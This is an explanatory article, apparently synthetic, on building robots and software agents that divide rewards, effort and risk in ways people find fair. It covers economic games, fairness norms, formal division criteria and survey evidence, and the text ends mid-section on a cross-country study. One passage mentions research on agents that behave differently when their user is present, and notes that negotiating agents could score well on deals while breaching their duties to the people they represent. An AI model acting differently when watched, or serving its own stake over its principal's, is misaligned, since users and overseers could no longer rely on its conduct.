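# Designing artificial agents that divide resources, rewards and risks in ways people find fair

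## What does it mean for an artificial agent to divide things acceptably?

Artificial agents are robots and computer programs that choose actions without a person directing each step, and many of those actions divide something among people. Suppose a robot runs a storeroom with two workers. It decides who carries the heavier of two boxes, who climbs a shaky ladder, and who gets the larger of two bonuses. In each case the robot is the allocator, which decides who gets what, and the workers are the recipients of a burden, a risk or a benefit. The pattern of these decisions over many shifts is the robot's distributive behaviour. It is acceptable when the people it affects judge the divisions appropriate. Economists have spent decades measuring such judgments, and people who build robots and software now draw on their methods.

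In *Towards a moral robot*, Victor, Yun and colleagues (2024) built a robot for almost this case. They ran an online game in which 188 people made decisions about rewards, efforts and risks, trained a model to predict those decisions, and installed it in the robot, which handed out reward, effort and risk tokens to pairs of people. They presented the work at a robotics conference in 2026 as *Socially Aware Robot for Reward, Effort, and Risk Distribution*. They used imitation, which trains a model to predict the division a person would choose. Reinforcement learning instead trains an agent by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. A language model is an AI system that is trained on text, answers questions and can act as an agent.

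### Third party, stakeholder, representative

The storeroom robot is a third party because it divides things between other people and keeps nothing. If it needs something that the workers also need, such as the only power socket in the room, it has a stake of its own. An agent can also act as a representative, bargaining over the bonus for one worker while the other worker bargains for herself. The same division can be acceptable in one role and objectionable in another. Few people would complain if a third party split the bonus evenly, but a worker whose representative offered half without asking her could reasonably say that the agent had given away money that was not its own.

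*Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) describes an algorithm for the third-party role. A robot hands a resource to one teammate at a time, without knowing at the start how skilled each of them is. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, a repeated choice among options whose payoffs can be learned only by trying them. The robot learns whom to favour from how each teammate performs, but it must give every human teammate the resource at no less than a set rate. A test with 290 online participants used Co-Tetris, a platform based on the video game, and varied how many blocks the less skilled player controlled. The fairness of the distribution had a significant effect on participants' trust in robots. The stronger player would probably have placed some of the weaker player's blocks better, so the robot's designer has to decide how much of the team's score to give up to guarantee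 the minimum rate.

### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

Most of the evidence on how people divide things comes from two simple experiments. In one, the dictator game, a player receives a sum of money and splits it with a recipient, who must accept the split. A dictator who cared only about money would give nothing, but many give something. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) follows earlier research in attributing this to the psychological discomfort of departing from an equal split.

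In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent of the money, and responders usually reject offers of about 20 percent, according to a summary of earlier experiments in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018). A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 percent on average and responders rejected 16 percent of all offers. The overall rejection rate is low partly because most proposers avoid offers that responders are likely to reject. When the sum was larger, proposers offered a smaller share of it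 and responders rejected less often.

An offer in the ultimatum game is ambiguous evidence about fairness, because a generous proposer and one who fears rejection may both offer 45 percent. The dictator game removes the fear of rejection, which isolates the willingness to share. In both games the person who divides the money also keeps part of it, unlike the storeroom robot, which has nothing to gain.

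They do suit an agent with its own stake, if a machine can have one. Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, tried to give OpenAI's language models a real incentive, in the form of tokens that pay for the use of the company's services. A gift shows generosity only if the giver would otherwise have wanted the money, so they first checked whether each model would pick the largest payoff for itself when nobody else was involved. Only the most sophisticated model in the study passed, choosing the maximum in 92 percent of trials. In the dictator game, that model shared at rates similar to people's, but it gave substantially less to the human experimenter or to a charity than to other AI agents. Reliably choosing the larger number is still weak evidence that the tokens matter to the model as money matters to a person.

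Agents that represent people raise a different problem, which is whose wishes the division should express. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of such agents, sets out that a person who lets an agent negotiate a medical bill or sell a bicycle gives it authority to bind them, private information and a stake in the outcome. The law attaches duties to that position. Tests of negotiating agents usually measure how often the agent reaches a deal and how much it gains, so an agent could score perfectly on deals reached while breaching all of its duties. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), agents play an ultimatum game over 100 dollars under varying instructions. With no user present, the responder's agent is addressed as the player and told that a larger share is better for it. With a user present, the proposer's agent is given instructions that leave out the payoffs,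 and it is told to ask the user for preferences before making or accepting a proposal. A few lines of text can thus change an agent's role from a player with something like its own stake to a representative of the user.

People also want different things when they act through a representative. De Melo and colleagues had participants either play directly or give an agent instructions in advance. Those who used an agent made fairer offers and, as responders, were more likely to reject unfair ones. Other participants, with no agent involved, decided beforehand how they would respond to every possible offer. They too became less willing to accept unfair offers, which suggests that planning ahead accounts for much of the effect. The pooled results of Oosterbeek and colleagues fit this explanation, since offers were higher and responders less willing to accept in experiments where people committed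 themselves in advance. A designer who wants an agent to divide as its user would must choose between the user's considered instructions and what the user would do on the spot.

### What a fairness norm is

A fairness norm is a group's shared judgment about which divisions are appropriate. This definition applies a broader account of social norms to division. *Normative Foundations of Human Cooperation* (Fehr and Schurtenberger, 2018) describes social norms as commonly known standards based on widely shared views of how group members ought to behave in a given situation. A norm therefore concerns what people ought to do, whether or not they do it.

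A sharing norm can exist even where people rarely share, which matters to anyone who hopes to infer norms from behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011, revised 2023) recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could make them share the catch. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few and might have concluded that no sharing norm existed, but the hunters' efforts to avoid one another are hard to explain without such a norm.

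A fairness norm also differs from a personal preference, which is what one individual wants or privately thinks is right. The two can diverge across a whole population. The same encyclopedia entry cites a survey in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. People's beliefs about what others think they should do often predict their behavior better than their own opinions do, so an agent that learned only private opinions could misjudge which divisions people will defend in public.

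A principle of justice, by contrast, is a claim about which divisions are right, whether or not the group approves of them. The divisions a group accepts may therefore differ from the just ones. The encyclopedia entry counts norms that discriminate against women and minorities among the many social norms that do harm. If everyone in the storeroom, including the women, expected men to receive the larger bonus, a robot that paid men more would comply with the local norm but would still, on most principles of justice, treat the women unfairly.

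### Measuring a norm by paying people to agree

If a norm is a shared judgment, asking people for their own opinions will not quite measure it. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, instead paid people for predicting each other's judgments. They gave 199 people a written description of a 10-dollar dictator game that the respondents would not play themselves. Respondents rated each of the eleven possible whole-dollar splits on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenters then drew one split at random and paid a bonus of 5 or 10 dollars, depending on the site, to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session. Even a respondent who privately saw nothing wrong with keeping all the money had to predict the most common answer to earn the bonus.

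Such a guessing game has many solutions, since respondents would also match if they all ticked the first box. The method works only if the shared norm is the most obvious answer for people to converge on. Krupka and Weber left out a "neutral" rating because it would have been an obvious choice with no connection to the norm.

They also varied the description. Some respondents read about a dictator who starts with all 10 dollars and may give some away. Others read about a game in which both players start with 5 dollars and the dictator may give or take. The possible final amounts are identical. Scoring the four ratings as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 produced these averages:

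| Dictator ends with / recipient ends with | Dictator starts with $10 | Each starts with $5 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 / $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9 / $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8 / $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7 / $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6 / $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 / $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| $4 / $6 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| $3 / $7 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| $2 / $8 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| $1 / $9 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| $0 / $10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

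The equal split is rated most appropriate in both columns, but the norm also assigns a degree of appropriateness to every other option. These ratings depend on the action as well as the outcome. Leaving the other person with 4 dollars is mildly appropriate for a dictator who gave them the money and mildly inappropriate for one who took a dollar away. An agent that compared only final amounts would miss this difference. The averages can also hide disagreement. Giving away all 10 dollars has an average rating of 0.18, close to neutral, yet 43 percent of respondents rated it very appropriate and 26 percent very inappropriate.

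Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties reported the same norm, so people who stood to gain from a norm did not appear to report a version that favoured them. Niszczota and Antoniou repeated the procedure in 2025 with a representative British sample of 1,153 people and a sum of 10 pounds. Respondents again rated the equal split most appropriate, both for a human dictator and for a language model acting on someone's behalf, but they rated most splits lower when the model made them.

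All these ratings reflect the views of the groups that gave them. In an earlier version of their paper, Krupka and Weber (2008) note that two populations may hold different norms and that a norm is likely to affect only people who see themselves as members of the group. Niszczota and Antoniou add that people favor an equal split less strongly when the dictator had to work for the money, as is usual with a bonus.

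### From a norm to a choice

Knowing the norm does not settle what a person will do, because following it costs money. Krupka and Weber combine the two considerations in a utility function, a formula that scores each action by how much the person values it:

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

Here π(a) is the money that action a leaves the person, V is the value they place on that money, and N(a) is the appropriateness rating, between −1 and 1. The number γ is the norm strength, or how much the person cares about acting appropriately. Fehr and Schurtenberger use a different form, in which the norm is a single level of cooperation c* and a person whose own level c falls short of it pays a penalty that grows with the square of the shortfall:

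u = x − γ(c − c*)² if c is below c*, and u = x otherwise

where x is the person's material payoff. Take a dictator with 10 pounds and a norm of giving 5. For any gift g up to 5, the formula becomes

u(g) = (10 − g) − γ(5 − g)²

With a norm strength γ of 0.3, each extra pound given costs the dictator a pound but shrinks the penalty. These effects balance when 0.6(5 − g) = 1, so the best gift is about 3.33 pounds. The dictator keeps 6.67, bears a penalty of 0.83 and ends with a utility of 5.83, compared with 5 for an equal split and 2.5 for giving nothing. Gifts above 5 cost money without reducing the penalty. At γ = 0 there is no penalty, and the best gift stays at 0 until γ passes 0.1. Above that, the best gift is 5 − 1/(2γ), which is 4.50 at γ = 1 and approaches but never reaches 5 as γ increases.

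The choice of formula affects the predicted division. With the measured ratings from the table and every dollar counting equally, Krupka and Weber's version predicts that a dictator who starts with all the money will keep everything if γ is below about 3 and split it equally if γ is above that. No intermediate gift is ever best. If both players start with 5 dollars, the switch comes at about 2.7, so some dictators who would have given nothing in the first case leave the other player's money alone. Real choices don't follow this pattern exactly, and Krupka and Weber fit them with a statistical model in which higher-scoring actions are more likely but never certain. They estimate that people will forgo roughly 5 dollars to act appropriately rather than inappropriately, and that this figure stays fairly constant across several versions of the game.

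The designer of an artificial agent must supply the terms of the formula. If the agent is a third party, it has no payoff of its own, so the money term disappears and any positive norm strength leads it to choose the highest-rated division. Whether that division is acceptable then depends on whether the designer measured the right group's norm. If the agent represents someone, the payoff is that person's, and somebody must decide whether to use the person's own norm strength or one the designer thinks decent. Raising the norm strength brings the agent closer to what the group approves of, even where the norm is discriminatory.

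## Which formal criteria can tell an agent that a division is fair?

Krupka and Weber collected ratings for eleven ways to split 10 dollars. A storeroom robot will face divisions that nobody has rated, so its designer needs a rule that applies to any division. *Exploring Relations among Fairness Notions in Discrete Fair Division* (Garg and Sharma, 2025) compares 22 such rules for indivisible items alone, and they give conflicting results even in very small cases.

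### Four rules and four plans

Suppose the robot can organize a shift in four ways. Plan A gives the two workers benefits of 5 and 5, plan B gives 6 and 9, plan C gives 5 and 13, and plan D gives 4 and 16. If u₁, …, uₙ are the benefits of the n recipients, four common rules for choosing a plan are:

- Equality: minimize the gap, max uᵢ − min uᵢ
- Maximin: maximize the smallest benefit, min uᵢ
- Nash welfare: maximize the product, u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ
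- Greatest total: maximize the sum, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

| Plan | Gap | Smallest benefit | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 5) | 0 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| B (6, 9) | 3 | 6 | 54 | 15 |
| C (5, 13) | 8 | 5 | 65 | 18 |
| D (4, 16) | 12 | 4 | 64 | 20 |

Equality selects A, maximin B, Nash welfare C and greatest total D.

Both workers would do better under B than under A. A division is Pareto optimal if no alternative makes someone better off without making anyone else worse off, and A is the only one of the four plans that fails this test. Equality by itself also ranks (0, 0) as highly as (5, 5). *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) notes that fairness alone is always trivial to achieve, since an agent can hand out nothing.

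Maximin, whose best-known defender is the philosopher John Rawls, avoids that waste here, but it depends only on what the worst-off person gets. It ranks A and C equally because the worst-off worker gets 5 in both. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations When Valuations Don't Add Up* (2020) describes a refinement, leximin, which breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person, and so on upward. Leximin ranks C above A. It would still rule out taking one unit from the worst-off person to give a thousand to someone slightly better off.

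The greatest-total rule has the opposite weakness. It ranks D above B because the second worker gains 7 while the first loses 2, even though the first worker already has less under B.

Nash welfare, which goes back to a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash, is the product of everyone's benefits, so it compares gains and losses in percentage terms. Moving from B to C cuts the first worker's benefit by 17 percent and raises the second's by 44 percent, so the product grows. Moving on to D cuts the first worker's benefit by 20 percent and raises the second's by only 23 percent, so the product shrinks, because 0.80 × 1.23 is slightly less than 1. *On Optimal Tradeoffs between EFX and Nash Welfare* (2023) notes that the literature often treats Nash welfare as a compromise between the total benefit and the benefit of the worst-off. When somebody must get nothing, the product is zero for every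 division and can't rank them. The usual remedy is to maximize first the number of people who get something, and then the product of their benefits.

### Items that nobody can split

Equality, maximin and greatest total all compare one person's benefit with another's. A different family of criteria uses only each recipient's own valuation of what everyone received. Let M be the set of all items, Aᵢ the bundle that recipient i gets, and vᵢ(S) the value that i places on any set of items S. Most of the theory assumes additive values, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its items. The two classic criteria are:

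- Envy-free: vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair of recipients i and j
- Proportional: vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n for every recipient i

With additive values, every envy-free division is proportional. If none of the n bundles is worth more to person i than their own, then their own is worth at least the average, vᵢ(M)/n. The reverse holds for two people but can fail for three. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one of three people values four items at 10, 6, 6 and 8 and receives only the first. That is a third of the total of 30, but this person would rather have the two items worth 6 each, which someone else holds.

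People can always divide a cake or a sum of money so that both criteria hold. A single indivisible item that two people want makes both impossible, since whoever goes without gets less than half and envies the other. Researchers have therefore defined weaker criteria:

- EF1, or envy-free up to one good: any envy that i feels toward j would disappear if some single item left j's bundle. Formally, vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ \ {g}) for some item g in Aⱼ.
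- PROP1, or proportional up to one good: i has a proportional share already or would reach it with one more item. Formally, vᵢ(Aᵢ ∪ {g}) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n for some item g outside Aᵢ.
- Maximin share: i gets at least as much as they could guarantee by sorting all the items into n piles and keeping the least valuable pile. Formally, vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ max min vᵢ(Pⱼ), where the maximum runs over all ways to sort M into piles P₁, …, Pₙ and the minimum over the piles.

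The maximin share is a threshold that depends on one person's valuations and the number of recipients, not on how well anyone else does. It therefore differs from the maximin rule, despite the similar name.

Suppose a client leaves a radio, a lamp and a mug for the two workers, who both value them at 6, 3 and 2. The total is 11, so a proportional share is 5.5. No combination of these items is worth exactly 5.5, so one worker always gets less than half and envies the other. No division is envy-free or proportional, but the weaker criteria still separate the four possible splits:

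| Split | Maximin share | EF1 | PROP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio / lamp and mug (6 against 5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radio and mug / lamp (8 against 3) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Radio and lamp / mug (9 against 2) | No | No | Yes |
| Everything / nothing (11 against 0) | No | No | Yes |

In the 6–5 split, the worker with the lamp and mug envies the other, but would not if the radio were removed, so EF1 holds. Adding the radio would raise that worker's total from 5 to 11, which is more than half the total value (5.5), so PROP1 holds too. If a worker sorted the items into two piles to make the less valuable pile worth as much as possible, the radio would go in one pile and everything else in the other. The less valuable pile would be worth 5, so the maximin share is 5, and both workers get at least that much.

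The bottom row shows that PROP1 can accept a division few people would call fair. One worker gets nothing, but the division passes because adding the radio would give that worker 6, which is more than 5.5.

Garg and Sharma map which criteria imply which others. For additive values and recipients with equal claims, the main links are:

envy-free ⇒ proportional ⇒ maximin share ⇒ PROP1

envy-free ⇒ EF1 ⇒ PROP1

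A proportional division always meets the maximin share, because the least valuable of n piles cannot be worth more than the average pile. The 8–3 split shows that EF1 does not imply the maximin share. The maximin share implies EF1 for two people, but not for three. If three people share five identical mugs, each has a maximin share of one mug, so a split of 3, 1 and 1 satisfies it. But someone with one mug would still envy the person with three, even if one of those three were removed. *The Power of Share-Based Notions in Proving Envy-Based Fairness Guarantees* (2026) concludes that neither comparing bundles nor guaranteeing a minimum share is entirely satisfactory alone.

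### What an agent can promise in every case

A criterion is of limited use to a robot if some situations have no division that meets it. People can always reach an EF1 division by taking turns to pick their favourite remaining item. Someone who picks earlier in each round has no reason to envy someone who picks later. The later person may envy the earlier one, but only because of the earlier person's first pick. If that item is set aside, the later person picks before the earlier one in every round. The division also meets PROP1, since EF1 implies it.

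Taking turns can still produce a lopsided result. In the example, one worker takes the radio, the other takes the lamp and the first gets the mug, which is the 8–3 split. Maximizing Nash welfare gives the 6–5 split, because 6 × 5 = 30 while 8 × 3 = 24. The greatest-total criterion ranks the splits equally, because they all add up to 11. Amanatidis and colleagues recount a proof that, with additive values, every division that maximizes Nash welfare is both EF1 and Pareto optimal. According to *On Optimal Tradeoffs between EFX and Nash Welfare*, no other rule that ranks divisions purely by the recipients' benefits guarantees EF1. This is a better argument for Nash welfare than the narrow margin by which it ranks C above D.

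Two people can also always get their maximin shares by having one sort the items into two piles and the other choose. Amanatidis and colleagues report that with three or more people, some cases have no division that gives everyone their maximin share, so an agent may have to settle for giving people a fraction of it.

EFX, a stricter version of EF1, requires envy to disappear when any single item is removed from the other bundle, even the least valuable one. The 8–3 split fails this test because the radio without the mug is still worth more than the lamp. With additive values, an EFX division always exists for up to three people, but *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) lists the question as open for four or more. The same paper gives cases where no Pareto optimal division is EFX, so an agent might have to waste some benefit to satisfy EFX.

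Additive values are a strong assumption. A second torch is usually worth less to someone who already has one, and values with such diminishing returns are called submodular. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) constructs a case with three people, eight items and submodular values in which no EFX division exists. *When One Good Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that EF1 and Pareto optimality can conflict for such values, even with only two people. A robot that maximizes Nash welfare is therefore guaranteed to satisfy both criteria when items are unrelated, but not when they substitute for one another.

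### A formula for disliking inequality

The rules above treat a recipient's benefit as given, but people also care how much others get. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, model this concern as inequity aversion, a dislike of getting less than others and, usually less strongly, of getting more. If x₁, …, xₙ are the payoffs of n people, person i values the outcome at

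Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0)/(n − 1) − βᵢ · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)/(n − 1)

where the sums run over everyone else. The weight αᵢ measures how much i minds being behind, and βᵢ how much i minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that βᵢ is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than αᵢ. Someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead, which they consider implausible. They put no upper limit on α. A person with an α of 4 would give up a dollar to cost someone richer 1.25 dollars.

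The formula explains why people turn down money in the ultimatum game. A responder who accepts 2 dollars out of 10 ends up 6 dollars behind the proposer, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α. Rejecting leaves both with nothing, which is worth 0, so the responder rejects the offer if α is greater than 1/3. More generally, a responder rejects any share of the total below α/(1 + 2α). An α of 0.75 gives a threshold of 30 percent, and the threshold approaches but never reaches one half as α grows.

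In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) pooled 289 estimates of the model from 40 articles and found a mean α of 0.467 and a mean β of 0.331. A responder with that α would reject offers below about 24 percent, which fits the finding that responders usually reject offers of 20 percent. However, the 95 percent interval for the mean α runs from 0.302 to 0.642, and a responder with an α of 0.302 would accept an offer of 20 percent.

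The storeroom robot cannot use the formula as its own goal, because the robot receives no payoff and the formula does not account for inequality between other people. But the robot can use it to predict how the workers will feel. With the mean weights, plan D is worth −1.6 to the worse-off worker, who would prefer that both got nothing. The two workers' combined value is 10.0 for A, 12.6 for B, 11.6 for C and 10.4 for D, so the greatest-total rule now selects B instead of D. Maximin now selects A instead of B, because the worse-off worker values B at only 4.6. A designer who applies maximin to these figures arguably counts inequality twice, once in the workers' feelings and again in the rule.

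Inequity aversion does not always show in behaviour. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment, run in four countries, in which nine people competed to make an offer to a single responder. Within about six rounds, the responder was getting almost everything. In their model, even people who strongly dislike inequality offer this much, because no bidder can prevent the unequal result alone and each would rather win than lose to another bidder. An agent that learned from such a market could wrongly conclude that the bidders approve of the division.

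### Merit, effort, need and prior disadvantage

In *Which Is the Fairest One of All?*, Konow (2003) groups theories of justice into four categories: equality and need, utilitarianism and welfare economics, equity and desert, and context. The criteria above cover only part of that list. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that envy-freeness, proportionality and their relaxations leave out need, merit and prior disadvantage. These criteria also leave out group membership. A robot that always gave a man the radio and a woman the lamp and mug would meet EF1, PROP1 and the maximin share each time.

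Suppose two workers, Ana and Ben, earn a joint bonus of 120 dollars for moving 120 boxes. Ana works four hours with an old trolley and moves 40 boxes. Ben works two hours with a new trolley and moves 80. The robot assigned the trolleys. Ben has to spend 30 dollars on medicine. He also has 50 dollars from an earlier bonus that a manager wrongly denied Ana.

| Basis for the division | Calculation | Ana | Ben |
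|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Half each | $60 | $60 |
| Merit, measured by output | One dollar per box | $40 | $80 |
| Effort | Shares of the six hours worked | $80 | $40 |
| Need | Ben's $30 first, then half each | $45 | $75 |
| Prior disadvantage | Equal totals, counting Ben's earlier $50 | $85 | $35 |

Merit and effort favour different workers here because the robot gave Ben the better trolley. People who favour payment by output hold workers responsible for everything they produce, even the part due to talent or good equipment. *A Positive Theory of Economic Fairness* (Konow, 1996) instead proposes an accountability principle, under which shares should vary with what people can influence, such as how hard they work, but not with what they can't, such as a physical handicap. Under this principle, Ben should not earn more just for having the better trolley. He also should not earn less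 if he stopped after two hours because of a back injury, so even hours worked are an imperfect measure of effort.

Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2005), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, tested which of these views people act on. Each of 96 Norwegian business students received about 50 dollars' worth of credit, chose how much to invest and was randomly assigned a return that doubled or quadrupled it. Pairs of students then proposed how to divide their joint income. The investment stood for effort and the rate of return for talent. In the paper's preferred model, 43 percent of students thought income should be divided in proportion to investment, 40 percent favoured equal division and 17 percent thought people should keep what they had produced. More than half therefore cared about how the income was produced, which inequity aversion alone cannot capture. The percentages depend on the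 statistical model, because most students also kept more than any of these ideals would have given them.

Dividing by need raises a different difficulty, because needs can exceed the amount available. *Sharing the proceeds from a hierarchical venture when agents have needs* (2026) analyzes rules under which each person keeps enough to cover their need and shares the rest. That works for Ana and Ben because the 30 dollars needed is well below the 120 available. If their needs came to 150 dollars, the robot would require another rule to decide whose need goes unmet.

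In *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, Boehmer and Kreisel (2026) account for prior disadvantage by giving each person i a starting level bᵢ and judging the division by each person's final level, bᵢ + vᵢ(Aᵢ). One of their examples is ARMMAN, an Indian organization that runs mobile health programs for new mothers. It can make only a limited number of calls each week and prioritizes mothers with low initial engagement so that different groups end up at similar levels.

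With this change, a division that meets EF1 is no longer guaranteed to exist. In one of their cases, two people share four identical items. One starts at 1 and values each item at 3, while the other starts at 10 and values each at 10. The first person envies the second, even after setting one item aside, unless they get at least three items. But then the second person has at most 10 + 10 = 20 and values the first person's position at 1 + 20 = 21 or more, even with one item removed. No complete division satisfies both. Boehmer and Kreisel therefore propose a weaker criterion that people can always meet by taking turns, with those at the lowest starting level picking first and others joining once everyone already picking has caught up with them.

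### What a designer has to know

Most of these rules need information that a robot does not automatically have. Equality, maximin and greatest total require benefits on a common scale. Suppose the first worker in the four-plan example had used numbers five times as large to describe the same benefits. The plans would become (25, 5), (30, 9), (25, 13) and (20, 16). Equality and maximin would both switch to D, and greatest total would switch to B. Nash welfare would still select C, because the change multiplies every product by five. However, Nash welfare depends on where zero lies. If the designer added 5 to the first worker's original figures to account for basic pay, the products for C and D would be 130 and 144, and D would win. Measuring benefits in dollars gives everyone the same units, but 10 dollars may matter far more to one worker than to the other.

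Envy-freeness, proportionality and their relaxations don't require comparisons between people, since each recipient judges every bundle on their own scale. The robot still has to learn those judgments. If values are additive, ten items require ten numbers from each person. Otherwise, each person may have a separate value for each of the 1,024 possible bundles. Having people pick items in turn requires much less information from them. *Witness-Certified Fair Division with Comparison Queries* (2026) studies fair division in which people answer only comparison questions.

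Workers may not report their values honestly. Suppose the robot maximizes Nash welfare using the values that workers report for the radio, lamp and mug, and tosses a coin to decide who gets the better side of the 6–5 split. A worker who claims to value the items at 10, 1 and 0 gets the radio for certain, because that division has a reported product of 10 × 5 = 50, far higher than any other. Requiring each worker's values to add up to 11 would not prevent this, since the false values already do.

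The inequity-aversion formula requires weights for each person and a decision about whom they compare themselves with. Storeroom workers might compare themselves with each other, the manager or last year's staff. Fehr and Schmidt treat that choice as an empirical question. Rules based on merit, effort, need or prior disadvantage require facts about people's lives and work. By defining effort as money invested, Cappelen and colleagues could measure it exactly. Boehmer and Kreisel assume that starting levels are known and comparable. In the storeroom, the robot can count boxes and hours, but it can take account of Ben's medicine only if he chooses to disclose it.

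## What do people choose when they divide things, and how stable are their answers?

Formal fairness rules conflict, so the designer of a storeroom robot needs a reason to choose one. One possible reason is that people already follow it when they divide things for others. Preference data, the records of what people choose, rate or vote for, can show whether they do. But people's answers vary with the question and the country, and sometimes from one day to the next.

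### One drink for two guests

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people to imagine managing a hotel and choosing one drink to serve to both guests in a room. Each participant saw 20 tables, one at a time, showing how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one table, the drinks were worth 3 and 4, 5 and 8, 4 and 11, or 2 and 12 to the two guests. The first drink is the most equal, the second is best for the less happy guest (maximin), the third has the greatest total, and the fourth makes one guest as happy as possible.

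Most tables did not separate the rules this neatly, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's 20 choices and estimated which rule described them best. They also varied the story:

| Version of the task | People | Maximin | Greatest total | Happiest guest | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant is the manager | 36 | 83% | 3% | 8% | 6% |
| Robot is the manager | 35 | 63% | 17% | 14% | 6% |
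| Robot serves two friends | 35 | 83% | 9% | 9% | 0% |
| Robot serves two strangers | 34 | 71% | 6% | 18% | 6% |
| Participant is one of the guests, without knowing which | 33 | 48% | 18% | 27% | 6% |

Maximin was the most common rule in every version. In the last row, people chose a division from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position in it would be their own. Fewer people followed maximin here, and more favoured the greatest total or the happiest guest. One participant explained that "one of us might as well be very happy". Rawls used the veil of ignorance to argue for maximin, so he would have expected the opposite shift.

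The researchers found no significant difference between the five versions (p = 0.88), but their test compared total scores on four rules that overlap heavily. The table implies that maximin best described the choices of 30 of 36 managers and 16 of 33 guests. Chance alone would rarely produce that gap, so the shift is probably real, although the samples are small and nobody's pay depended on their choices. People behind the veil also disagreed more with one another. A model fitted to half the participants predicted 73 percent of the other half's choices in the manager version and 60 percent behind the veil, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

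Other participants served the same two guests two or three drinks in a row. Maximin best described the combined result for 87 percent of people who served two drinks and 71 percent of those who served three, but it described their individual choices less well. They seem to have used later drinks to make up for earlier ones. A robot that applied maximin separately to every shift would not do this, so a worker who got the worse task on Monday would get no priority for the better one on Tuesday.

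Gates and colleagues did not test Nash welfare, which would pick the third drink in the example because its product, 4 × 11 = 44, is the largest. They also left out effort and need, so their results apply to recipients with equal claims.

### Acceptable shares that people would still swap

The hotel managers were third parties, but the 150 participants in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025) judged divisions as recipients. Each participant imagined being one of four pirates who had divided ten items, and judged ten such divisions. Some participants answered "Do you find your share acceptable?" Others could keep their share or swap it for another pirate's.

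In one of the scenarios, which Han and colleagues reproduce, the ten items are worth 236 dollars to the participant, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth 73 dollars together. This is 31 percent of the total, more than the proportional share of a quarter. If another pirate had the diamond, the radio and the stone bust, which are worth 101 dollars to the participant, the participant could reasonably call the 73-dollar share acceptable and still ask to swap.

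Among people who saw the same kinds of information, those asked whether their shares were acceptable judged them fair significantly more often than those who could swap. People who could swap judged envy-free divisions fair much more often than proportional ones, partly because nobody with an envy-free share can gain by swapping. When people rated acceptability, Hosseini and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. The researchers concluded that selfishness was the main motive for swaps, even though participants earned a flat dollar whatever they chose.

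The threshold for an acceptable share was fairly low. Participants accepted 85 percent of proportional shares and 78 percent of shares that were only proportional up to one good, but the difference was not significant. People who saw only their own share were clearly less likely to accept it when it was worth less than the maximin share. Above that level, even half the treasure was not significantly more acceptable than a share slightly below a quarter. However, each comparison used about 60 answers per type of division, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

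Participants were more likely to find their share acceptable when they saw everyone's items, but less likely when they also saw how much the other pirates valued those items. Yet people who knew the other pirates' values made fewer swaps that would benefit themselves at someone else's expense. Workers could therefore rate the same division differently depending on whether a robot shows them only their own share or also what the other worker received and how much that worker values it.

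### Merit, luck and country

None of the pirates had done anything to deserve a larger share. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) studied how people respond when one person might have done so, in an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Participants acted as third parties and decided whether to redistribute real money between two others, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* adds that the recipients were workers on an online labour platform, and that either their performance or a lottery could determine who received a bonus.

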